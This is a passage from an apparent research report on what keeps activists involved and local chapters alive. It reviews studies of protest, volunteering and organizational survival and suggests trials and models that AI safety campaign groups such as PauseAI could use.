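The students in the Hong Kong experiment already shared classes and could see each other between marches all year. The experiment is therefore better evidence for bringing along people who already know each other than for introducing strangers at a potluck. PauseAI UK already asks its local groups to arrange transport to protests. If the Hong Kong result carries over, filling one minibus from Leeds should raise next year's attendance more than bringing the same number of people from a dozen towns.

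### When a bigger crowd keeps people away

An earlier experiment at the same university seems to point the other way. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and had them guess what share of the other students in the study planned to. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks later they asked everyone whether they had gone.

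Hearing the figure raised turnout expectations among students who had guessed too low and lowered them among students who had guessed too high. Students were more likely to march when they expected fewer others to be there. Among those who had guessed too low, about 8 of the 585 who heard the figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not hear it. Among those who had guessed too high, about 18 of the 248 who heard it marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not.

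Just 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the drop among the low guessers is only weakly significant. But the low and high guessers moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if people are less likely to march when they think more others will. Students trying to please the researchers would more likely have followed the crowd.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People may feel that a march already large enough doesn't need them. They may fear that the authorities will crack down on a big one. Or they may want to show their friends how committed they are, which is easier at a small march. The researchers expect large numbers to encourage people, however, in a sudden uprising that will either topple a government or fail.

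The two Hong Kong results are compatible because they concern different people. The 2016 students learned about the plans of hundreds of fellow students, most of whom they would never meet, which affects whether one more marcher seems necessary. The later experiment changed how many people in a student's own small group had a reason to go, which affects whether the student has anyone to travel with and talk to. Cantoni and colleagues also measured attendance at a march the next day, while the effect of classmates in the later study appeared only after a year.

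An organizer might therefore do better to tell someone that a friend is going than that 300 people are. For an ordinary meeting, though, expecting a good turnout may help, because a meeting of three people can feel like a failure, whereas a march can feel too big to need another person. The regulars at the Los Angeles meetup kept coming partly because they knew enough others would be there.

### A trial that AI safety groups could run

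By June 2026 PauseAI had more newcomers than it could take in. Drawing lots would be a fair way to decide who gets personal attention first, and would also create a comparison group without taking anything away from anyone.

A trial of retention could start with new applicants who live near a local group. PauseAI would introduce a random half of them to a member and two other newcomers nearby, and each group of four would go to the newcomers' first three meetings together. The other half would get the same number of messages from a coordinator they never meet, so that extra reminders would not explain any difference in retention.

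PauseAI could also test whether responsibility matters by holding a second random draw among the same applicants. Half would get a small job, such as booking the room or greeting newcomers, whether or not they had companions. This would help separate the effect of responsibility from that of companionship, which da Rui and Fournes credit together.

Before starting, PauseAI would need to decide what counts as staying. It could count anyone who did something for the group in the fourth, fifth or sixth month after applying, according to attendance sheets and task records. The analysis should include everyone in the draw, even those who never replied or whose companions didn't turn up. A short survey after a year could identify people who had left the group but still worked on AI risk.

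Suppose 20 percent of newcomers without companions are still active after six months, and companions would raise this to 30 percent. PauseAI would then need about 580 people in the trial, 290 in each half, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At 200 applications a month, recruiting them would take about three months if everyone lived near a group, but many don't, so a year is more realistic. PauseAI could also test the effect of jobs with the same 580 people, but would need many more to find out whether jobs and companions work especially well together.

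Testing invitations from friends would be simpler. Each member would list ten friends, and a coordinator would randomly pick five for the member to invite, then follow up with the member about each one by name, as the Ohio organizer did. The member would not invite the other five for a few months. If 10 percent of the friends picked for an invitation and 2 percent of the others came to a meeting, the trial would need about 135 friends in each group, or 27 members. Testing whether they stayed would take many more members. If 30 percent of those who came were still active six months later, that would be 3 percent of the friends picked for an invitation and 0.6 percent of the others, and PauseAI would need nearly 100 members to take part.

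Some members will refuse to leave a close friend uninvited. A few Turnout Nation captains insisted on a smaller comparison group for their lists. Members could invite such friends and leave them off the list, as long as they did so before the draw.

Newcomers without assigned companions would still make friends in the pub after meetings, so the retention trial would probably understate how much companions help. PauseAI could avoid this by randomizing towns instead of people, but with only ten or twenty towns, one unusually good organizer could skew the result.

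## Studies that follow activists over years

Bursztyn and colleagues followed their Hong Kong students for a year, which is long for an experiment but short compared with the time some people spend in a movement. Other researchers have tracked activists for decades or asked them to look back over a similar period. These researchers couldn't randomly assign who had friends in the movement, so selection effects are again a problem, but their work covers the years in which people marry, move house, change jobs and lose interest.

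### Staying, moving, pausing and leaving

The sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown describes four paths people take after joining a movement. They may stay in the same group, transfer to another, pause and come back later, or leave for good. In *Disengaging from political activism*, a review of research on why activists quit, Simiti (2024) warns that it is often hard to say who has left. Kathleen Blee, who studied racist organizations, met people who went to meetings without considering themselves participants, and others who claimed to be members but did very little.

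An attendance sheet doesn't show why someone stopped coming. If Ruth stops attending the Leeds group in May, she might have moved to York and joined a group there, be looking after a sick parent until the autumn, or have given up on AI risk. An organizer could find out about the move by phoning her, but even Ruth may not know whether she is taking a break or leaving.

Corrigall-Brown studied these paths using a survey that followed a random sample of American high school seniors from 1965 to 1997, when they were about 50. *Review of Patterns of Protest* (Rosenthal, 2012) reports that 65 percent took part in a movement organization or in politics at some point. As young adults, about 30 percent engaged in "contentious" politics, a term that usually covers protest. Only about 5 percent did so throughout.

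Roughly one in six of the young activists kept going, while the others paused or left for good. The figures cover political activity of any kind, so the 5 percent should include people who switched causes. Staying in one organization for thirty years must be rarer still. Even 5 percent may be too high, because only 56 percent of the original respondents remained in the survey by 1997, and people who stick with a survey that long probably stick with other things too.

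Many people who leave activism come back to it. According to Rosenthal, family and work cut into the time people gave to politics, but those with more education tended to move in and out of activism instead of dropping out. Tripp and Gage (2018), in *Late Bloomers*, found that half of the people who protested later in life had protested before, which is a good reason for a group to stay on friendly terms with members who stop coming.

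Surveys of crowds suggest that more people stay involved, but they overrepresent regulars, who are more likely than other people to be at any given march. *Understanding persistence in the resistance*, by Fisher and Jasny, describes research that found a high proportion of repeat participants at the large protests in Washington after Donald Trump's first inauguration. If 100 people went to all ten marches in a series and 900 others each went to one, the average crowd would contain 100 regulars and 90 others. More than half of those surveyed would be regulars, even though nine in ten of all the people who marched did so only once.

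### The Freedom Summer applicants two decades later

McAdam contacted the Freedom Summer applicants again about twenty years after the project. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) compares 212 people who had gone to Mississippi with 118 who had withdrawn, together about a third of the applicants in the original study. One aim was to test the popular belief that 1960s activists had grown out of politics and become yuppies.

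On the whole, the volunteers stayed politically active. Both they and the people who had withdrawn had been active before the summer of 1964, but the volunteers were much more active afterward, and the gap between the groups grew. Two decades later the volunteers still did more. Many had moved to other causes, and Publishers Weekly lists the women's, antinuclear and environmental movements among them. The volunteers also started full-time work later than the people who had withdrawn and were more likely to divorce. They earned less, partly because they looked for work connected with activism.

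Volunteers who kept in touch with others from that summer were the most politically active. According to a passage from McAdam's book quoted in *Activism and social linkages*, those still active in the 1980s had stronger ties to other activists and to political organizations than those who had stopped. Going to Mississippi made people more likely to belong to such organizations later, and members were more likely to be active. The volunteers may therefore have kept going partly because they still had a group to be active in.

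This is some of the best evidence that ties help people stay, but the ties could also be a result of staying. Someone who still went to antinuclear meetings in 1975 would keep running into old friends from Mississippi, while someone who had stopped going would gradually lose touch. McAdam had no application forms to check for friendships after 1964, so he relied on what people remembered in the 1980s.

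A related problem is that those who withdrew had fewer ties to other participants than the volunteers did, and that difference alone could have made them less active in later years, whatever happened in Mississippi. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, an essay on McAdam's book, nevertheless finds the book's argument persuasive because the two groups were so similar at the start. McAdam used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to deal with the difference in ties, but it can adjust only for what the forms and questionnaires recorded.

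McAdam found that other kinds of youth service don't necessarily have the same effect. In a lecture described in Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*, he contrasted Freedom Summer with Teach For America, which sends recent graduates to teach in schools in poor areas. People who completed the program later did less civic work than people who had turned down a place, so sharing an intense experience with other committed young people is evidently not enough to keep them engaged.

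In the winter of 2010–11, students occupied a building at the University of Kent in Britain for nearly a month to protest against higher tuition fees. Nulman's *Political Engagement Trajectories of Youth Activists Following Recruitment into High-Intensity Mobilisation* uses interviews with 12 of the most involved to trace what they did until 2016. Those who had done little activism before the occupation generally kept it up, while the more experienced cut back. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, since the study covered only 12 people and their reasons varied widely, but it gives organizers a reason not to assume that experienced activists will stay involved.

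### What kept peace activists going

James Downton and Paul Wehr interviewed thirty peace activists in Colorado for *The Persistent Activist* (1997), and in *Persistent Pacifism* (1998) they developed a theory of how such people stay committed. They argue that commitment grows with the strength of a person's bonds to the organization, its leaders, its beliefs and fellow activists. Friendship is only one part of this, so an activist with many friends in the group may still drift away if they dislike the leader or have begun to doubt the cause.

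Downton and Wehr also looked at cross pressures, meaning the competing demands that families, employers and others make on an activist. Having a job and children didn't rule out long-term activism, but people needed to be good at fitting their commitments together. When they felt worn out, they could do less for a while, vary their activities or move to a different kind of activism. Some activists who seem to be losing commitment may therefore be making changes that help them stay involved.

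Plowshares activists risk much more. They break into military sites, damage weapons or equipment, often with hammers, and usually wait for the police. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* opens with three nuns, aged 54 to 67, who prepared for worship one Sunday in 2002 by putting on white protective suits marked "Citizens Weapons Inspection Team." They then cut their way into a nuclear missile site in Colorado, and all three went to prison.

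According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, Nepstad relied mainly on 54 surveys and 35 interviews. Nepstad also spent time at Jonah House, a community that leaders of the American Catholic left had founded in Baltimore. In Nepstad's account, the American movement lasted because communities like this one sustained their members' commitment.

Members prayed together and held retreats and services, often just before an action. These rituals reminded them why they had taken on such a risk and connected it with a faith most had held since childhood. The communities also made it possible to take part while raising children and earning some money. Sharing a house kept living costs low, and others could look after the children or cover the bills when someone went to jail. Couples with children could take turns, so that one parent was always at home.

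Living among people who agreed with them also made it easier for the activists to hold their beliefs. Hammering on a missile silo sounds mad to most people, but it seems reasonable when half the people at dinner have done it. Fear of human extinction from AI is much more common than it was, but someone may still start to doubt it if nobody else at work or at home takes it seriously. Spending an hour a month with eight others who share the worry could help, even if none of them become close friends.

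The psychologist Bert Klandermans distinguishes three kinds of commitment that such practices may strengthen. Affective commitment is attachment to the group, normative commitment is a sense of obligation, and continuance commitment comes from what a person would lose by leaving. In Leeds, Ruth enjoys seeing Dan and the choir singer, thinks she ought to do something about AI, and would lose a role she has become good at if she left. Klandermans thinks one kind can make up for another. Ruth might keep attending through a winter of dull meetings out of duty, or keep coming for the company when she feels less sure that the campaign is working.

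These studies have the same weakness as surveys of people who joined. The thirty people Downton and Wehr studied were persistent activists, and Nepstad mainly studied people who had taken part in a movement that survived. People who quit may have had just as many friends, rituals and offers of babysitting. The interviewees were also looking back, and someone who has spent twenty years in a movement may give the people in it much of the credit for their staying.

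More recent interviews have the same limits but support the same conclusion. Caren, in *Mobilization Spring Update*, summarizes a study by Mathis Ebbinghaus of 38 Black Lives Matter activists in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They first protested out of grief and anger at the killing of George Floyd, and because the pandemic had left them isolated. More than two years later, those still involved had come to regard one another almost as family. If that is typical, organizers won't learn much about how to keep people involved by asking why they joined.

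### Friends inside a group and friends outside it

The most direct test of whether ties keep people in a group comes from research on ordinary voluntary associations. For *Social Networks and Organizational Dynamics* (1992), Miller McPherson, Pamela Popielarz and Sonja Drobnič interviewed people about the groups they had belonged to and the people they were close to. The interviews used a life history calendar, a grid of years on which people first marked events such as moves and births, to make it easier to remember when each membership began and ended.

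McPherson and colleagues then used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a remaining member will leave in each period. Small differences in this chance add up over time. If 6 percent of a group's remaining members leave each month, half will be gone after about 11 months. At 3 percent, it would take nearly two years.

Members with more connections inside a group tended to stay longer, and those with more connections outside it tended to leave sooner. Leaving one group and joining another was especially common among people with weak ties, or with ties to people of a different age, education or background. McPherson developed the wider theory with James Ranger-Moore in *Evolution on a Dancing Landscape*, which treats groups as competing for members through the networks that connect people.

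Ruth's friends outside the group can draw her away from AI campaigning even if they don't disapprove of it, because they give her other things to do and she has only so many free evenings. One invites her to dinner on the letter-writing evening. Another persuades her to try a running club that meets at the same time as the PauseAI group. Someone whose friends think the cause is silly has a further reason to leave, as McAdam and Paulsen's work on opposition from family would suggest.

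When Ruth brought her brother-in-law along, she turned a tie outside the group into one within it. If McPherson and colleagues are right, this should help keep her involved as well as add a member. Organizers could also invite partners and friends to a potluck without expecting them to campaign, which would be kinder than encouraging members to see less of their other friends.

The other parts of life a person cares about may matter as much as the number of friends they have there. Simiti reports work by Florence Passy and Marco Giugni suggesting that political commitment tends to fade when it has little connection to the people around an activist at home, at work or in their studies. Ruth's friends may never worry about AI, but she could give a talk at the hospital on the use of AI in prescribing. That would connect her campaigning to her work and give her colleagues some reason to ask how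 it was going.

The finding about ties to different kinds of people is awkward for groups that want to broaden their membership. A nurse who joins a group of software engineers probably has more friends outside the group than another engineer would, and more friends unlike its members, so the nurse would be more likely to leave. Recruiting two nurses at once might be more effective than recruiting one, though McPherson and colleagues didn't test this.

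This study doesn't settle whether friendships keep people in a group, because members who already plan to leave may stop making friends there. The data on friendships and membership dates came from the same interviews, and people may forget groups they belonged to only briefly. Most of the groups had nothing to do with politics, let alone AI. But the study has an advantage over interviews with long-serving activists because it included people who had left.

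### When friends leave together

If friends help keep a person in a group, that person should be more likely to leave when they do. Rickard Sandell found that members of a Swedish temperance organization between 1896 and 1937 became more likely to leave after other members did, especially when those who left were friends. Sandell and Charlotta Stern also argued in *Group-Size and the Logic of Collective Action* (1998) that people in this movement responded to a fairly small circle of others rather than to the movement as a whole. The data are historical, so the findings don't depend on former members' memories.

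Even good records can't easily show that one departure caused the next. A bitter argument at a meeting might drive out three friends independently. Job offers may have mattered more than friendship when the core of the Los Angeles meetup left for Berkeley. Walgrave and colleagues (2006) note in *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles* that many people sometimes leave a movement at once because it is losing momentum.

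If friends do follow one another out, a group with close friendships could have better retention in most months but much worse retention occasionally. Ruth might leave after Dan, and her brother-in-law after her. Helen could reduce the risk by making sure Ruth gets to know other members before Dan leaves, and by ringing her soon after he goes, since she may be deciding whether to come again.

Relationships can also drive people out even when nobody else has left. Involve's *Why do people continue or stop participating?*, which draws on interviews in the UK, found that friendship was crucial to keeping people involved, but one interviewee had stopped because the group seemed "bitchy and backstabby." Rebecca Klatch's research also found that activists sometimes joined a group because they agreed with its politics and left because of painful relationships within it. Counting friendships would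 miss this, since two members who have fallen out may still know each other well.

### Burnout

Burnout is long-term exhaustion and stress that leaves an activist unable or unwilling to go on. Simiti describes research by Paul Gorski and Cher Chen in which activists who had burned out reported worse mental and physical health and hopelessness. The most committed activists seem to be especially at risk. In a study of American animal rights activists, Gorski and colleagues found that those who burned out were those who described activism as their core purpose in life.

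This is a serious problem for AI safety groups, because some of their members think everyone they love may die within a few years. A person who believes that will find it hard to take an evening off. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who put her degree on hold, may well stay involved for years, but an organizer who looked only at the hours she worked would probably notice trouble too late.

Driscoll (2020) asked environmental activists how they persisted despite burnout. Many spent time in nature. Some concentrated on what they could control, tried to be realistic about how much could change, or decided they had no choice but to carry on. Others had built their careers around the environment, so work and activism no longer competed for their time. Relatively few people who worry about AI can build a career around it, and those who like their current jobs may not want to.

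Friends can help a member who is burning out by noticing it and taking over some of the work, but they can also make the burnout worse if the member feels unable to let them down. Ruth's small job gives her a reason to come back each week. If she also takes on the press, the accounts and the next protest, she could keep working out of loyalty to her friends until she has to quit entirely. Telling volunteers from the start that they can hand a task to someone else or take a month off would probably keep more of them from quitting than another social evening would.

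### Belief, results, responsibility and time

Besides friendship, several other things could explain why people stay, most obviously belief in a group's ideas or strategy. People do leave because they lose that belief, but Simiti also describes activists who quit for lack of time while still fully committed, and later returned.

There is better evidence that it matters whether people feel their own work makes a difference. Passy and Giugni surveyed members of a major Swiss solidarity organization, part of a movement that campaigns on behalf of people elsewhere. The best predictors of how much members did were whether an activist had recruited them and whether they thought their own contribution was effective. The survey covered only people who had stayed members, and those who do more may come to feel more effective as a result. Even so, it suggests that an organizer who works only on friendships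 is neglecting members' sense that their work is effective.

AI campaigners may find this especially difficult. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow argues that activists become more disillusioned when a movement has ambitious aims and achieves much less. An international treaty to pause AI is a very ambitious aim, and a member could spend years writing letters without any sign that the treaty is closer. A meeting with an MP or a story in the local paper is a small but visible result.

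The evidence on responsibility is less clear. Members often lose commitment in hierarchical organizations, where they have little say and fewer chances to make friends. Yet some bureaucratic organizations keep their members committed, and some groups without formal leaders do not. This research is also about having a say in decisions, which is different from having a job to do. Ruth's job of booking a room may also lead to friendships, since it brings her into contact with everyone who comes.

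The effect of free time on activism varies across studies. Marriage, children and full-time work reduced activism in some, increased it in others and made no difference in the rest. Researchers have often treated signing a petition and risking prison as the same, though they make very different demands on a parent.

Moving away is a simpler reason for leaving. Involve found that people often stopped participating because they had moved or no longer had time, even when they had enjoyed the group. Once Ruth moves from Leeds to Bristol, she won't go to weekly meetings in Leeds, however many friends she has there. If there is a Bristol group, Helen could introduce her to somebody in it before she goes, so that she knows someone at her first meeting.

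## Comparisons of local chapters that lasted and chapters that folded

Whether a chapter survives is a different question from whether its members stay involved. A chapter can outlast all of its founders, and it can fold while its former members keep campaigning elsewhere. The two are still connected, because people can't keep attending a group that has stopped meeting, as may happen when the person who books the rooms moves away and nobody takes over.

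Researchers who compare chapters can also look at factors that studies of individuals tend to miss, such as how leaders divide the work and whether the group has money.

### Han's matched pairs

Before running experiments with emails and phone calls, Hahrie Han spent two years observing twelve local chapters for *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Six belonged to a national environmental association and six to a national association of doctors, and Han gave both associations pseudonyms. Han paired chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities with similar people, but one chapter in each pair got more people involved. Han told Good Authority that much of an organization's success is outside its control, and that the pairs were a way to see whether its own choices mattered.

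Besides mobilizers and organizers, Han describes a third type, lone wolves, who try to gain influence through information, such as legal briefs and comments on proposed rules. In Leeds, a lone wolf might spend three weekends writing a response to a government consultation on AI. A mobilizer would email the consultation to 800 people. An organizer would ask Ruth and two others to run an evening where newcomers wrote their own responses, and afterward talk to the three of them about how it went.

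The strongest chapters combined mobilizing with organizing, according to the Commons Library's review of the book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. A chapter needs both because big events bring in new people, and one-to-one work turns a few of them into leaders who can run the next event.

*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post by an organizer at EA Netherlands, quotes Han's comparison of the environmental chapters. All three high-engagement chapters, and none of the low-engagement ones, held events that were both social and political, such as dinners, happy hours and bike rides. Two of the high-engagement chapters also held regular evenings for phoning other activists. At one, people spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks, and a man who finished his calls early stayed to keep his friends company.

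The strong chapters let volunteers plan events and make decisions about them. At one weak chapter, a staff member told activists exactly what to do, to make it easy for them. Two of the strong chapters also put people into campaign teams with a clear goal and an end date, whereas activists on standing committees could drift for months or years. Since the strong chapters offered both company and responsibility, Han's comparison can't show which did more to keep people involved.

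The contrast in social events is striking, but it comes from only six chapters. If three of the six had held such events for reasons unrelated to engagement, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were the strong ones. Han compared many activities, so a perfect split on one of them could be luck. Low engagement could also explain the lack of social events, since Han notes that the weak chapters couldn't get enough people to make a happy hour worthwhile.

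The EA Netherlands organizer thinks effective altruism groups have put too much effort into a small, dedicated core and should do more mobilizing. Some student AI groups may have the same problem. Georgia Tech's organizers deliberately spend their time on the most promising people, which leaves less for everyone else.

### Leaders who develop other leaders

Marshall Ganz teaches a team structure that organizers often call a snowflake. One person at the center coaches about five others, each of whom leads and coaches a small team. With five people per coach, the structure holds 31 people, and nobody has to look after more than five. In many volunteer groups, one energetic person would be trying to keep in touch with all thirty others.

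Ganz and other researchers distinguish a real team from a set of committed people who each pursue their own projects, such as a press officer and an events planner who hardly speak. Members of a team have a common purpose, depend on one another's work, and agree on how to make decisions and share information. They also have different skills, and the membership stays fairly stable.

The Obama campaigns used this structure on a large scale. Volunteers who did well at a first task could go on to lead a neighborhood team, in which different people took charge of phone calls, canvassing and data. Han says that in 2012, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 of these teams, which brought 2.2 million volunteers into the campaign.

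Each team averaged three leaders and about 220 volunteers. Three people can't get to know 220 others well, so the campaign must have organized a fairly small core and mobilized most of the rest. It also had paid staff, a famous candidate and an election date after which everyone could stop. Its figures suggest that a team structure can grow very quickly, but not that the teams would have lasted for years.

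### The Sierra Club's local groups

*Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) compared many more groups, all from the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. In 2003 the club had about 750,000 members and 343 local groups, run by elected volunteer committees. The study used phone interviews with committee chairs and written surveys of committee members to investigate why some groups did better than others. Its main group-level analyses cover 167 to 180 groups.

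They measured three results. The first was public recognition, meaning how often officials, journalists and candidates came to the group for its views or support. They also counted how many people took part in its activities, and asked committee members whether volunteering had improved skills such as delegating and public speaking.

Most Sierra Club members had joined by mail, without any contact with their local group. The median group had 1,091 members, but only 27 people took part regularly or from time to time. It had four core activists, defined as volunteers giving at least five hours a week. PauseAI US asks its local leaders for about the same amount of time, so by this measure a chapter with one such leader has a quarter as many core activists as the median Sierra Club group.

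Groups with twice as many core activists had roughly a fifth more participants, after Andrews and colleagues accounted for membership on paper, money, local politics, teamwork and the group's activities. Groups that scored one standard deviation above average on the researchers' teamwork scale also had about 11 percent more participants, other things being equal.

Groups with more members also had more participants, but this association was no longer detectable once the researchers accounted for core activists. Neither a favorable local political climate nor money from the wider club made a detectable difference to participation. Money that a group raised itself was associated with higher participation, perhaps because fund-raising events bring people together. The conclusions were similar when the researchers used local income and education instead of the chair's view of local politics.

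Public recognition depended more on the place. Membership, money from the club and local politics together explained 13 percent of the differences in recognition between groups. Adding leadership and activities raised this to 48 percent, but a favorable political climate still mattered a good deal. Teamwork had no clear effect on recognition. In *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, Han, Andrews and colleagues found that, among 226 of the club's local bodies, those with more skilled and committed leaders had a greater political presence.

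Groups that ran more hikes and trail repairs had more participants but no more recognition. Groups that did more lobbying, public campaigning and election work had more recognition. An AI safety group might similarly find that a pub quiz draws many people but doesn't interest the local MP.

Committee members who worked as a team reported learning more, as did those who had attended more training. But together, the factors the researchers measured explained only 14 percent of the differences in how much people thought they had learned. Lisa Renstrom, a former president of the club, said in *What Makes Civic Associations Work* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that investing in local leaders had been "a monumental shift" and was still producing results.

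### Whether good leaders make strong chapters

The Sierra Club data come from a single period, so strong groups may have attracted good leaders rather than been built by them. A capable newcomer to a city would probably rather join a lively group of thirty than a tired group of three. A group with more participants also has more people to choose from when it needs someone to give five hours a week.

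Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that people get involved through activities, which committed activists have to organize first. This is plausible for a group's earliest days. Later, the influence probably runs both ways, and a single survey can't measure how strong it is in each direction.

The study also measured participation at one point in time, not retention. The researchers excluded groups that were reorganizing, for instance because they no longer had an elected committee. Those groups were probably the closest to folding, and data on them might have been the most useful for understanding why groups fail.

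AI safety organizations could get better evidence by recording how much time each chapter's leaders give and how well they work together, then checking participation a year later. They could also compare chapters whose leader left for reasons unrelated to the chapter, such as a partner's new job, with similar chapters that kept their leader. If the chapters that lost their leader did worse afterward, popularity alone would be less likely to explain the link between good leaders and strong chapters.

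### How many groups survive

*American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) describes a survey of 411 US peace groups in 1988 and a follow-up in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. By then, 90 of the groups had folded, stopped working on peace, or become unreachable. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim, 2012) tracks 177 environmental groups over seven years, during which 35 became inactive.

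| Type of group | Period | Groups | Share that folded | Approximate loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, budget of $30,000 or more | 1988–1992 | 272 | 14% | 4% |
| Peace, smaller or unreported budget | 1988–1992 | 139 | 37% | 11% |
| Environmental, with paid staff | 2003–2010 | 101 | 14% | 2% |
| Environmental, all volunteers | 2003–2010 | 76 | 28% | 5% |

If PauseAI France's ten new local groups folded at the same rate as small peace groups, about one would fold in the first year and nearly four within four years. Most small peace groups survived even while interest in their cause was collapsing.

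New AI groups could easily do worse, however. Both studies covered only groups that lasted long enough to get onto a list and then answer a survey, so they mostly miss groups that gave up after two meetings. The North Carolina groups had existed for an average of 23 years, and the researchers excluded student groups. On the other hand, the peace figures may overstate how many groups folded. They include 33 groups that the researchers presumed had folded because their mail came back and nobody could reach them by phone, and some of these may only have changed address.

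### Age, money and formal structure

Sociologists have long argued that new organizations are fragile because people are still learning their roles and outsiders don't yet trust them. A newer version of this idea puts the greatest danger slightly later, because a group can survive for a while on its founders' enthusiasm and initial money, then get into trouble when these run out. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo found this pattern, which they called a liability of adolescence, among the peace groups in *Organizational mortality in a declining movement* (1995). A chapter that looks healthy at six months may therefore still have its riskiest period ahead.

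Edwards and Marullo also found that small local peace groups were more likely to fold if they lacked a minimum of money and formal structure. In studies like these, formal structure means things like a board, legal registration and an annual budget. Among the North Carolina groups, those with more of these features folded less often, but the difference was no longer clear once Kim accounted for membership, activities and other characteristics. Groups that expect to last are also more likely to register.

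In North Carolina, groups with more members were more likely to survive. The effect of paid staff is harder to assess. Volunteer-run groups folded twice as often as those with staff, but Kim found no clear benefit from having staff after adjusting for other differences. Edwards and Marullo found that small local peace groups with a moderate amount of professional staffing were more likely to fold than groups run entirely by volunteers. Staff bring skill and time, but they also have to be paid every month.

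In both studies, groups that lobbied state or local government were more likely to survive. Peace groups that got involved in party campaigns were more likely to fold, as were North Carolina groups involved in lawsuits. The lawsuit result makes sense because a lawsuit can drain a small group's money. It is less certain that lobbying helps groups survive, since a group that is already falling apart won't arrange many meetings with officials.

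### Ties to other organizations

In *Strategy matters*, Edwards and McCarthy (2004) studied which local chapters of Mothers Against Drunk Driving survived in the short term. Chapters were more likely to survive if they had a patron when they started and many weak ties in their community. But those that grew out of an existing group, or whose leaders already knew one another through civic work, were less likely to last.

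This is a problem for anyone who hopes to start an AI chapter by taking over part of an existing group. One possible reason is that people who arrive together from another organization still have that organization to go back to. Strong ties among leaders helped chapters survive unless the chapter put a lot of emphasis on helping victims of drunk drivers. PauseAI chapters campaign rather than care for victims, so founding one with a close friend may be reasonable.

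Formal links to a larger organization have had mixed effects too. In North Carolina, the odds of folding were about 2.7 times as high for affiliated groups as for independent ones, although the estimate is imprecise. Kim also cites Frank Weed's finding that anti-drunk-driving chapters under strong central control were more likely to disband. This may be because local leaders know their town better than headquarters does, or because headquarters intervenes mostly in chapters that are already struggling.

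Walker and McCarthy's *Legitimacy, strategy, and resources in the survival of community-based organizations* covers groups in low- and moderate-income American communities between 1990 and 2004. Belonging to a larger organizing network seemed to help these groups survive, mostly by giving them better access to resources. A new chapter should therefore ask what a parent organization will provide. A logo and a monthly list of instructions may be of little use, but planning for the loss of a local leader, as PauseAI Germany does, is practical help.

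### The freeze, Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) presents the campaign that followed as a model for people who want to stop the AI race. In November 1980, 59 percent of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed a freeze. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all passed. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York.

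The decline was also quick. A directory meant to list every US peace group had 8,800 entries in 1986 and 7,700 a year later. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament organization. Pam Solo, one of the campaign's key staff members, later blamed some of its difficulties on power struggles, poor coordination and too many activities without a clear direction.

The merger gave remaining activists an organization to join, and older religious and pacifist organizations had already kept peace work going through earlier slumps. Before it shrank, the campaign may also have contributed to the treaty the two governments signed in December 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, though people disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. If the time for slowing AI is as short as Gates thinks, it would be better for a campaign to change policy and fold after five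 years than to last thirty years without changing it.

The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization, grew rapidly after its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's congressional office in November 2018. It had several hundred local groups, called hubs, by 2020. Many hubs later shrank or became inactive, but the organization survived and was one of Irreplaceable's partners in the 2026 walkout.

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 and let almost anyone who accepted its principles form a group and act in its name. Police arrested more than 1,000 people during its London protests in April 2019, and groups soon appeared in dozens of countries. The movement lost momentum after 2019, but some activists who left it continued their climate activism in newer campaigns such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil.

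The figures for Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion are mostly totals from when they were growing, so they can't be used to calculate survival rates like those for the peace groups. The pandemic stopped many meetings in 2020, just as both movements needed to turn a rush of newcomers into stable groups. Their decline fits the idea that mobilizing without enough organizing doesn't last, but it also fits the simpler explanation that public attention moved elsewhere and people were stuck at home.

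### What a new AI chapter could copy

Having a second leader is the easiest practice to copy. Helen could ask Ruth to chair every other meeting, give her the passwords, and introduce her to the librarian who lets them use the room. Then, if Helen leaves, Ruth can send out the next invitation that week. For Ruth to be a leader rather than an assistant, Helen would have to let her make some real decisions, including ones Helen would have made differently.

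Roles should also have end dates. Ruth might agree to book rooms until the spring march, then decide whether to continue, swap jobs or take a rest. This borrows the end date from Han's campaign teams and gives Helen a natural time to ask how things are going. A chapter with only six people doesn't need a media coordinator, a data captain and a treasurer, and two or three jobs that people actually do would be enough.

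Links to established bodies are worth having, but the drunk-driving study supports building many acquaintances over a wholesale transfer from one existing group. The Leeds group could borrow a church hall, give a talk to a hospital union branch and get to know a lecturer at the university. The church, the union branch and the lecturer would not have to endorse a pause. If the library closed or PauseAI UK ran out of money, the group would still have somewhere to meet and people to ask for help.

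## Models of recruitment, dropout and small scattered groups

Simple arithmetic can show how much a group would gain from recruiting more people or keeping them longer, and how long the gain would take. All the numbers below for Leeds and its neighbors are invented for illustration, while those for PauseAI UK and published experiments are real.

### How large a group becomes

Suppose five people sign up with Ruth's group in Leeds each month, one of the five becomes an active member, and 10 percent of active members drop out each month. With four active members, the group loses an average of 0.4 a month and gains one, so it grows. With ten, it loses an average of one a month, which cancels out the gain. Active membership therefore settles at the number of new active members per month divided by the monthly dropout rate, here 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10.

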